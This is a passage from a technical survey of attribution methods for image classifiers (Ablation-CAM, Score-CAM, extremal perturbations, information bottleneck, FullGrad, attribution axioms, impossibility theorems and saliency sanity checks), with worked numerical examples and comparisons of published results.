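On ResNet-50, the head is linear, so the drop z − z_k equals the channel's total gradient × activation exactly. One backward pass would give all 2,048 drops at the last convolutional layer. Desai and Ramaswamy found almost no difference between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM there. When they kept the highest-scoring 20% of pixels, the class probability fell by an average of 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. Ablation helped more on VGG-16, where the head is not linear and the gradient only estimates the drop. With 30% of pixels kept, the probability fell by 38.9% with Ablation-CAM and 43.4% with Grad-CAM.

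However, Ablation-CAM shares a flaw with RSI-Grad-CAM. Both count the size of a channel's activations twice, first in the channel's weight and again when they multiply that weight by the activations to form the map.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a layer's channels to mask the image and leaves the layer unchanged. It enlarges each channel to the image's size, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by the result. The channel's weight comes from the difference between the class scores of the masked image and a baseline image.

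This measures whether the region where the channel is active is enough to recognise the class, not whether the network uses the channel. A channel that the head doesn't use can still get a large weight if it is active on the dog.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm applies a softmax across the channels to differences in logits, while their text describes the weights as post-softmax outputs of the network. The choice of output matters, as it does with Grad-CAM. The map for "tiger cat" also covered a dog when the weights came from logits, but singled out the cat when they came from post-softmax outputs.

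On 2,000 ImageNet images with half the pixels hidden, the probability fell by 31.5% with Score-CAM, 47.8% with Grad-CAM and 47.0% with RISE. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues on a VGG-16 with batch normalization, Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM by only 2 points at the last pooling layer. Score-CAM's large advantage in the original paper may therefore depend on details of the setup.

### Searching for a small mask that is enough

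Instead of trying random masks, a program can search for the best one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the fraction a of the image that stays sharp, blur the rest, and look for the mask that gives the highest logit:

m_a = argmax f(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m of area a,

where m ⊗ x is the image blurred outside the mask. They repeat this for several areas and choose the smallest one whose logit reaches that of the original image. Earlier work added penalties for the mask's size and roughness to the objective, which left it unclear how to compare masks found with different penalties. Fixing the area avoids this. The masks must still be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that fool the network.

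For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than the whole photograph. Blurring a region of about 20% lowered the logit roughly as far as blurring everything. In principle, no smaller mask of the same kind would be enough, but only if the search finds the best mask at each size. It may not, because it climbs the gradient of the logit with respect to the mask.

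Fong and colleagues also apply the method to channels. They give each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet one mask value, multiply all of the channel's units by that value, and run the remaining layers. In one example, 25 channels are enough to reach the original logit. Averaging the masks over all images of a class shows which channels are most often needed for that class. To find out what those channels respond to, Fong and colleagues generate images that produce similar activations in them.

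### Adding noise to a layer

Setting a channel to zero can produce activations that the later layers rarely receive. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace activations with noise that has the usual mean and variance of each unit. Let R be a unit's activation and ε the noise. Their information bottleneck passes on

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

with a separate λ between 0 and 1 for each unit. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. The method adjusts the λs to keep the classification correct while letting as little information through as possible:

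loss = classification error + β · information.

A larger β removes more information. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write r = (R − μ)/σ. The standard formula for the difference between two normal distributions then gives the information as

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ · [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1],

which we divide by ln 2 to get bits. At λ = 0 this is zero. At λ = 0.5, a unit two standard deviations above its mean passes about 1.2 bits, while a unit exactly at its mean passes about 0.5. Adding the bits over the channels at each location gives the map.

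Schulz and colleagues show that this formula can overestimate the information but not underestimate it. If an area scores zero bits and the network still predicts the class, the prediction does not need the information from that area. The unaltered network may still use that information. For example, when two areas contain the same evidence, the bottleneck can replace one with noise and keep the other.

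The guarantee also covers only the layer's units, so the network may still use the pixels beneath them through neighbouring units, as with blank areas in HiResCAM maps. Schulz and colleagues chose a middle layer of ResNet-50 because a later one would give blurrier maps. They also smooth the λs during the search, since strides and pooling otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map, much as they do in gradient maps.

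### What the gradient estimates

A gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal perturbation. Gradient × activation uses the gradient to estimate the effect of ablation, which may be too large a change for the estimate to be accurate.

Researchers use the same estimate for language models under the name attribution patching. The estimated change in the output from replacing a hidden activation a with a value a′ from another prompt is (a′ − a) times the derivative of the output with respect to a. With a′ = 0, the predicted fall in the output is gradient × activation.

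### Two units that can replace each other

Even exact perturbations give different answers when units are redundant. Take the output

z = max(y₁, y₂), with y₁ = y₂ = 1.

Removing either unit leaves z at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The output has no ordinary derivative at this tie, because raising either unit raises z while lowering either one alone has no effect. Max-pooling software usually sends the whole gradient to one of the tied units. In the table, this unit is assumed to be y₁.

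| Calculation | y₁ | y₂ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit | 0 | 0 | The output can do without either one |
| Keep one unit | 1 | 1 | Either one is enough |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0 | The software broke the tie in favour of y₁ |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | The units share the credit |

A Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over both orders in which the two units can be added. The first unit added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each unit scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and the scores sum to the whole output. No removal in this example lowers z by 0.5, so the score is a share of the credit rather than the effect of a particular ablation.

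If y₁ rises to 1.01, removing it lowers the output by only 0.01, yet gradient × activation gives it 1.01 and y₂ nothing. If y₂ were the larger unit, it would get all the credit instead. The Shapley values barely change, to 0.51 and 0.50. Single ablation correctly shows that the network barely needs either unit when the other is present, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither unit matters. A search for the smallest sufficient mask would keep one unit and drop the other, which is just as easy to misread.

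RISE's doubled gap also gives 0.5 for each unit at the original tie. With more features, the two averages differ because RISE mostly samples masks that keep about half of them, while Shapley values give equal weight to every number of features kept.

Exact Shapley values become impossible to compute as the number of channels grows. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible subsets. According to *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, LIFT-CAM estimates the channels' Shapley values with DeepLIFT and uses them as channel weights.

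### Cost and settings

The table gives the number of network runs per map. The occlusion row uses the 64-pixel square and 8-pixel steps that Petsiuk and colleagues chose for their comparison, on an image 224 pixels wide.

| Method | What changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | pixels | 441 | 0 |
| RISE, VGG-16 | pixels | 4,000 | 0 |
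| RISE, ResNet-50 | pixels | 8,000 | 0 |
| Ablation-CAM, VGG-16 | channels | 512, upper layers only | 0 |
| Score-CAM, VGG-16 | pixels, masked by channels | 512 | 0 |
| Extremal perturbation, image | pixels | 1,600 per area | 1,600 per area |
| Extremal perturbation, channels | channels | 300 per mask size, upper layers only | 300 per mask size, upper layers only |
| Information bottleneck | units in a layer | 100 | 100 |

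Running time is not proportional to the number of passes through the network, because hardware can process many altered images together. Score-CAM needs hundreds of passes, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it only about eight times slower than gradient methods on their setup.

The extra computation does not always improve localization. In Fong and colleagues' pointing game results, extremal perturbations scored higher than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 (88.0% against 86.6%) but lower on ResNet-50 (88.9% against 90.4%). Each extremal perturbation map combined masks of four different areas and so took 6,400 optimization steps.

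The size of the occluded area also affects what a perturbation can reveal. A small square may cover only one of two redundant objects, such as the two traffic lights in Lundstrom and colleagues' photograph, and barely change the output. A larger square can cover both but gives a less precise map. At inner layers, the window covers more of the grid, and Rao and colleagues found that scores there spread slightly more into neighbouring image regions.

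The replacement value can add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to the network. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. A low score for a region may therefore mean that the perturbation failed to remove the evidence.

The bottleneck depends heavily on β. With k units in the layer, Schulz and colleagues got similar maps at β = 0.1/k and 1/k, but at 1000/k the noise removed all the information and the map became uniform.

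### Combining methods and choosing where to start

Several methods try to keep the advantages of real perturbations with less computation. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines channel weights from gradients with weights from perturbations. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe Opti-CAM, which adjusts the channel weights for each image until the resulting mask gives the highest logit. Fel's *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) uses only perturbations but chooses the masks more evenly than random sampling would, which halves the computation time compared with earlier methods of this kind.

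*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a better starting point for a search over image regions. "Initialization" here refers to the search, not the network's weights, and requires only forward passes. The usual greedy search divides an image into 64 regions and repeatedly restores the region that raises the class score most. It can start badly when regions are useful only together. For instance, if the output is y₁ · y₂, restoring either region alone does not raise it.

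The TRACE method tests whole sets of regions. It samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. The best set supplies the first regions in the ranking, and a greedy search orders the rest.

On photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of forward passes from about 4,080 to 3,730. The deletion score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Another initialization in the paper, CoPAIR, starts from pairs of larger regions. It raised the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.704 on CLIP RN101, a convolutional network trained to match images with captions, but slightly lowered it on ResNet-101.

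The search selects regions by how well they support the class when the rest of the image is missing. The insertion score measures the same thing, so the search has an advantage on that test. However, the search does not have to find every redundant piece of evidence, so the network may still recognise the class without the top-ranked regions.

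## Formal properties: what each method guarantees and what no method can

When two units can replace each other, ablation gives both a score of zero, while Shapley values split the credit equally. More measurements would not show which is right, because the two methods define a unit's contribution differently. Sundararajan and colleagues described a related problem. If removing the highest-scoring pixels hardly changes the output, the attribution may be poor, the network may behave oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They therefore turned to axioms, properties that a method should have on every network and that can be proved or disproved on paper.

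### Six properties and how to test them

Sundararajan and colleagues stated five of these properties for pixels, and Dhamdhere and colleagues discussed the last one for hidden layers. The table restates them all for the units of a layer.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A layer's scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline | Add up the scores and compare |
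| Sensitivity | If only one unit differs from its baseline value and the output differs too, that unit's score is not zero | Change one unit of the baseline layer and look at its score |
| Insensitivity | A unit that never affects the output scores zero | Disconnect a unit from the layers above and look at its score |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores | Compare the map for the difference between two logits with the difference between their maps |
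| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | Rebuild a layer without changing the function and recompute |
| Layerwise conservation | Every layer's scores add up to the same total | Compare the totals of two layers |

Insensitivity is the dummy axiom that Grad-CAM violates.

A single ReLU shows why gradient × activation is not complete. Take g(y) = max(y − 1, 0) at y = 1.1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the whole output. (Dhamdhere and colleagues, who use this function, print an activation just below 1, but there the slope is zero and the score is correct.)

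The next table is for networks with ReLUs and biases. LRP has no baseline, so it counts as complete if its scores add up to the logit.

| Method | Has | Lacks, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Insensitivity, linearity, invariance | Completeness and conservation: slopes are not shares of the output. Sensitivity: the slope is zero under saturation. |
| Gradient × activation | Insensitivity, linearity, invariance | Completeness and conservation: the biases above the layer account for part of the output. Sensitivity: saturation. |
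| Grad-CAM | Invariance | Linearity: the final ReLU. Completeness, conservation, sensitivity and insensitivity: averaging the derivatives moves credit between locations or cancels it. |
| Conductance | All except sensitivity | Sensitivity: units that return to their baseline values can take the credit on the way. |
| LRP, epsilon rule with ε near 0 | Same as gradient × activation | Same as gradient × activation, which it equals here. |
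| LRP, z-plus rule | Completeness, conservation | Sensitivity and linearity: it drops negative contributions. Insensitivity and invariance: it can credit units whose effects cancel. |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity, conservation | Invariance and insensitivity: its multipliers depend on how the layers are built. |
| Ablation | Sensitivity, insensitivity, linearity, invariance | Completeness and conservation: removing units one at a time misses redundancy and counts joint effects twice. |

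For pixels, completeness implies sensitivity. A pixel that stays at its baseline value scores zero in integrated gradients, so if only one pixel changes, it must get the whole change in the output. Conductance can fail sensitivity because a hidden unit can change along the path and then return to its baseline value. Suppose the output is y₂ − 4 · y₁ · y₂ and both units start at 0. First y₁ rises to 0.5, then it falls back to 0 while y₂ rises to 1. Only y₂ ends at a new value, and the output goes from 0 to 1, but the conductance of y₂ is 0 and that of y₁ is 1.

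Completeness also constrains only the sum of the scores. For the output 2y₁ + y₂ with both units at 1, the scores 2.9 and 0.1 have the correct sum and rank the units correctly, although the units contribute 2 and 1. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, therefore also ask for proportionality, which means that removing either of two groups of pixels with the same total score should change the output by the same amount.

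### How far the axioms narrow the choice

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics, where the same problem arises in dividing a shared cost. Under this theorem, only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, insensitivity and invariance together. They acknowledge that averages over several paths also satisfy all four. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), and x₁ goes from 0 to 1 while x₂ goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole straight path. Raising one input at a time and averaging over both orders attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

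The symmetry axiom singles out the straight line among the paths. It requires two inputs to receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values both at the baseline and at the image. Conductance can violate this axiom at a hidden layer. In the earlier example with the output y₁ · y₂, both units went from 0 to 1, but conductance gave 0.75 to the unit that turned on late and 0.25 to the other.

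### The same function, built in two ways

Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong without implementation invariance on two small networks:

first: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
second: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

If x₁ is below 1, both output 0. Otherwise their inner sums are the same. They therefore compute the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, both output 1, and the methods give these scores for x₁ and x₂:

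| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In the first network, the input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.5. In the second, both the input and the output rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. A derivative depends only on the function a network computes, so it is the same for both networks.

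Subtracting the second network from the first gives zero for every input. By linearity, DeepLIFT still gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5, although neither can affect the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists DeepLIFT as having insensitivity, which this example contradicts. The same survey rates LRP's invariance differently in two of its tables, and whether LRP is invariant depends on the rule. With the biases in the denominator, the epsilon rule equals gradient × activation and is invariant. Without them, it gives the same scores as DeepLIFT in this example and is not invariant.

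In the first network, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give x₂ a score of zero for every input, because the signal passed back to its ReLU is never positive. But raising x₂ from 0 lowers the output whenever x₁ is above 1.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies implementation invariance on the grounds that scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. That is a fault if the scores are meant to explain the function the network computes, but someone studying the mechanism inside a particular network may want that information.

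### Invariance when networks do not share units

For pixels, invariance is easy to state, because two networks that classify the same images have the same inputs. Their hidden layers may have different numbers of units, and no unit in one need correspond to any unit in the other. Leino and colleagues solve this by comparing one unit at a time. As before, h computes the layer's activations and g computes the output from them. Two such cuts are equivalent for unit j if

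- unit j has the same value in both for every image, and
- setting unit j to any value z, while the image stays the same, gives the same output in both.

The axiom of slice invariance requires unit j to have the same influence in two equivalent cuts, even if the other units are completely different. The preprocessing axiom requires a hidden unit that always reproduces the value of some input to have the same influence as that input.

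For the inputs themselves, they require three properties. In a weighted sum, an input's influence is its weight (linear agreement). If two functions have the same derivative with respect to an input on all the images under study, the input has the same influence in both (distributional marginality). The influence over a mixture of image sets is the weighted average of the influences over the individual sets (distribution linearity).

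Only the average derivative meets these requirements. For a single image, we can replace the function with a weighted sum that has the same derivative there. By marginality the influence stays the same, and by linear agreement it equals the derivative. Distribution linearity extends this to any set of images. For a hidden unit j, we build a new cut whose layer contains only the original image and unit j. This cut is equivalent to the original one for unit j, and preprocessing lets us treat the unit as an ordinary input. Its influence must therefore be the average of ∂g/∂aⱼ, which is internal influence.

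The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that internal influence is better than conductance, because linear agreement already defines importance as sensitivity. Conductance measures contribution, giving each input to a weighted sum its weight times its change, so it fails that axiom, as any measure of contribution must. Leino and colleagues support their view that influences need not add up by citing two measures of voting power, only one of which is complete. Which measure is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are.

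Slice invariance helps choose between the two ways of integrating through a hidden layer. In the earlier example with the output x₁ · x₂ and the units y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, the straight line gave y₂ two thirds. If y₁ is simply x₁, it gives y₂ only half, although neither y₂ nor its effect has changed. Conductance gives y₂ half in both cases because it uses only the unit's own values and derivatives at states the network actually produces. This argument for conductance's curved path doesn't depend on accepting integrated gradients for pixels, but it has to be weighed against symmetry, which favours the straight line.

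### Relevance for pixels that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues construct a case in which the z-plus rule of LRP fails badly. They join four photographs into one image and give each its own classification head, with zero weights to the other three. They then insert a linear layer below the head. Most of its units pass on what the head received before. One additional unit sums the activations from the three disconnected photographs, and another computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the head with equal weights, so they cancel and every output stays the same.

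Suppose the connected photograph contributes 5 to a unit in the head, and the activations of the disconnected photographs add up to 95. The unit now receives 5, 95 and −95, which still add up to 5. The z-plus rule uses only the positive contributions, so it sends 95% of the relevance to photographs that cannot influence the score. In Rao and colleagues' example maps for VGG-19, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs in this way. Gradient × activation and the epsilon rule pass back amounts of opposite sign, which cancel at the pixels.

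The construction shows that no theorem can rule out z-plus crediting large contributions that partly cancel, and such contributions are common in trained networks. However, no one would deliberately train a network like this one, and without the extra layer LRP located the correct photograph almost perfectly.

### FullGrad: scores for the biases

In the example g(y) = max(y − 1, 0), the score of 1.1 exceeds the output because it leaves out the bias of −1. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give every bias its own score. For any ReLU network,

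f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ_b b · ∂f/∂b,

where the second sum runs over every bias in every layer. In the example this gives 1.1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0.1. The same equation holds for g after a cut, so the bias terms above the layer are what a gradient × activation map leaves unexplained. Their total can be large, because batch normalization acts partly as a set of biases, which Srinivas and Fleuret found to be often much larger than the explicit ones.

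A convolutional layer adds the same bias b at every location of channel k. The bias term at location u is b · d(k,u), where d(k,u) is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's value before the ReLU. These terms form one map per channel.

Their theorem about maps with one score per input, mentioned earlier, rules out having both of these properties:

- **Completeness**, in a looser sense than before: the map and the image together determine the output.
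- **Weak dependence**: while the image stays within one linear region of the network, the scores depend only on that region's weights and bias.

With D inputs, weak dependence forces the map to compress a region's D weights and one bias into D scores, so some regions with different weights or biases get the same map. Their outputs differ on nearby images, and the map can't determine which output is correct. (Strictly, the argument needs scores that vary continuously with the weights and bias, since a sufficiently erratic code could pack D + 1 numbers into D.)

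Integrated gradients is complete, so it must violate weak dependence. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). All three points lie in the same region, where the slope for x₁ is three times the slope for x₂, but the ranking reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is counter-intuitive only if the scores should measure sensitivity, because x₂ contributed more during the early part of the path.

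The theorem does not apply to FullGrad, which assigns more scores than there are inputs. Its scores for inputs and biases add up to the output and stay tied to the linear region. FullGrad also handles saturation without a baseline, but for 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer constant and nothing to x, so a user learns little about the image.

The FullGrad heatmap no longer has the guarantee. To produce it, the method takes absolute values, rescales and enlarges each channel's map, and adds the maps together. It omits the biases of fully connected layers because these have no spatial location. The heatmap has one score per pixel, so the theorem applies to it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the processing to suit the task. Maps made with absolute values did well in tests that removed pixels from photographs, but maps that kept the signs worked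 much better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, a user can do no better than random guessing when inferring a model's behavior from the scores of a method that is both complete and linear. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. A class is rich enough if it contains functions with many linear pieces, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

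A layer with one unit a is enough to show the mechanism. The baseline is 0 and the present value is 1. Consider two possible networks above it:

| | From a = 0 to 0.5 | From a = 0.5 upwards | Output at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | stays at 0 | rises with slope 2 | 1 |
| g₂ | rises with slope 4 | falls with slope 2 | 1 |

Completeness requires the unit's score to be 1 in both networks, but slightly increasing the unit's activation raises the output of g₁ and lowers that of g₂. Any rule that uses only the score to predict the direction of change must therefore treat the two networks alike. If it predicts an increase with probability q, it is right about g₁ with probability q and about g₂ with probability 1 − q, which is no better than random guessing. The same holds for conductance and integrated gradients in larger layers when the output is a sum of such functions, one per unit.

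The plain gradient isn't complete, but it distinguishes the two networks, with values of 2 and −2, though only for changes that stay on the same linear piece. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. Here that means raising the unit slightly and reading the output.

The theorem limits the conclusions that scores satisfying completeness and linearity can support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading networks exist in the class but not that a given trained network is one of them.

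At an intermediate layer, the result depends on the layers above the cut. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, g is a weighted sum, so dividing a unit's score by its change from the baseline gives the slope. The three fully connected layers of VGG-16 allow pairs like g₁ and g₂, and every layer added to g allows more such pairs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failing on such complicated functions is less surprising than failing on simple ones. It proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make scores for single features fail, and proposes scoring groups instead. For two units with the output max(y₁, y₂), a group score can represent the loss of the whole output when both are removed, which no pair of separate scores can. The paper also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which is a little unfair because they advise testing the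 model directly.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a stricter standard than faithfulness. An explanation must contain information about the function that the prediction does not. The gradient of a piecewise constant function fails this standard because it is zero almost everywhere, whichever such function the model computes. The score of 1 for g₁ and g₂ also adds little, since anyone who knows the outputs at the image and the baseline can get it by subtraction.

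Stability conflicts with usefulness in a similar way. A user may want a unit's score to change only slightly when the unit's value y changes slightly, and the score's sign to show which way to move y to get a desired decision. Suppose the network accepts when y is at least 1 or at most −1, and the user can change y by no more than 1. From y = 0.1 only an increase can lead to acceptance, and from y = −0.1 only a decrease can. The score must therefore jump at y = 0, or be zero there and indicate no change, although either direction would work.

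*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different collinear features, so a complete ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next and can't be stable. The core proof has been verified in Lean, a proof checker. If two channels in a convolutional network detect the same pattern, retraining may therefore reverse their order. The result doesn't rule out a faithful ranking of the channels in one trained network.

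## Sanity checks: does the map depend on the trained network and the chosen class?

Axioms specify how a method must behave on every possible network, but we can learn little from them about its maps on the networks people train. Experiments on trained networks can test two minimum requirements. The map should change if random numbers replace the trained weights, because the network then loses everything it learned. The map should also change if we explain the class "black widow" instead of "Welsh corgi" on the same photograph. Several popular methods fail one or both tests, but researchers disagree about how much a pass or a failure proves.

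### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after they had randomized some of its weights. In the cascading version, they randomize the layer that produces the logits, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the first layer. In the independent version, they randomize one layer and keep the rest as trained.

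They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized the labels of its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps can't show how either network relates images to labels.

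Adebayo and colleagues measured the change with the rank correlation between the two maps, computed once on signed values and once on absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs they added SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares edge directions. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

| Method | Random weights, from the logits down | Shuffled labels |
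|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, more fragmented |
| Gradient × activation, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the object stays | signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | changes, but still covers most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no change | not described |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The "no change" in the table is too strong for Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* reports that a bug in the original code kept both methods' maps identical when early layers were randomized, but the maps do change at that stage. They stay nearly the same when only later layers are randomized, which is still a serious failure because those layers determine the class.

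The results for gradient × activation depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose a layer has the activations (5, 1, 0, 0), and randomizing the layers above it changes the gradients from (2, 3, −1, 4) to (−1, 2, 3, −2). The scores then change from (10, 3, 0, 0) to (−5, 2, 0, 0). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 for absolute values and −0.33 for signed values. Someone who looks only at which parts of the map are brightest will see no difference, even though the strongest unit has switched from supporting the class to opposing it.

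Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomization test also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation when similarity was measured by SSIM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse maps are structurally more similar before and after randomization. Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have few cells.

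Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. They show how a convolution can produce such a map. Suppose the filter (−1, 1) slides over the pixels (2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5), and the results go through a ReLU and are added up. Only the ReLU at the step from 2 to 5 is on, so the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). In uniform areas, neighbouring ReLUs have the same on-off pattern and the gradient is constant, while at an edge the pattern changes.

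### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces recognisable pictures even when the network's weights are random. They prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever logit it is computed for.

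Filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, so adding them up reconstructs it, up to scale. For example, with the two-pixel patch (1, 0) and eight filters pointing in evenly spaced directions, three filters have a positive dot product with the patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). If each receives a backward signal of 1, the map at the patch is their sum, (2.4, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch.

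When the layers above have random weights, half the signals are negative. The plain gradient keeps them, so the filters cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals. With hundreds of filters, the remaining filters still surround the patch evenly, so their sum again points towards it.

The reconstruction works because filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels need at most about a thousand copies for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reconstructed the image less accurately than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even on a smaller image.

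DeconvNet ignores whether a ReLU was on, so it produces noise in the same simple network. With max-pooling, it behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the winning unit in each block is usually one whose ReLU was on. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' observation that DeconvNet fails in a network without pooling.

Trained filters reconstruct only part of the image, because many respond to edges and drop patches without them. To find out which layers do this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 only up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The map lost more of the background with each trained convolutional layer up to the start of the fifth block, and loading trained weights into later layers made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore shows which patterns the network's convolutional layers let through, but hardly anything about how the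 head uses them.

In another experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as "busby". The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, while the gradient map changed a lot. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradient map depends on the class. The evidence is weak, because shattered gradients could also change that much between two nearly identical images assigned the same class.

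### How later layers lose their influence

Layer-wise relevance propagation with the z-plus rule fails for a different reason. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% and 60%. The table shows the relevance at each layer on the way down, from two different starting points.

| Layers crossed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
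|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one,

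C = c · γᵀ.

For any starting relevance v, C · v = c · (γᵀv), which is the fixed pattern c times a single number. The layers near the output can then change only the map's overall magnitude, and rescaling the map for display removes that effect.

Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. With 1 × 1 convolutions, the convergence happens separately at each location. Larger filters overlap, so they spread it across the map, though more slowly than fully connected layers do. Computing the map at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 may therefore not help much, because the relevance has already passed through three fully connected layers.

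To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed each back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified backward rules they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, including the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. DeepLIFT and the simplest form of the epsilon rule, which equals gradient × activation, did not converge.

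DeepLIFT escapes because its positive and negative amounts, r⁺ and r⁻, mix at every layer. For a unit whose activation is above its reference, the positive amount is

r⁺ (below) = W⁺ᵀ · r⁺ + W⁻ᵀ · r⁻,

where W⁺ holds the layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative ones. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, so that r⁺ passed only through W⁺ and r⁻ only through W⁻, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only this part of the rule. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found DeepLIFT sensitive to random weights.

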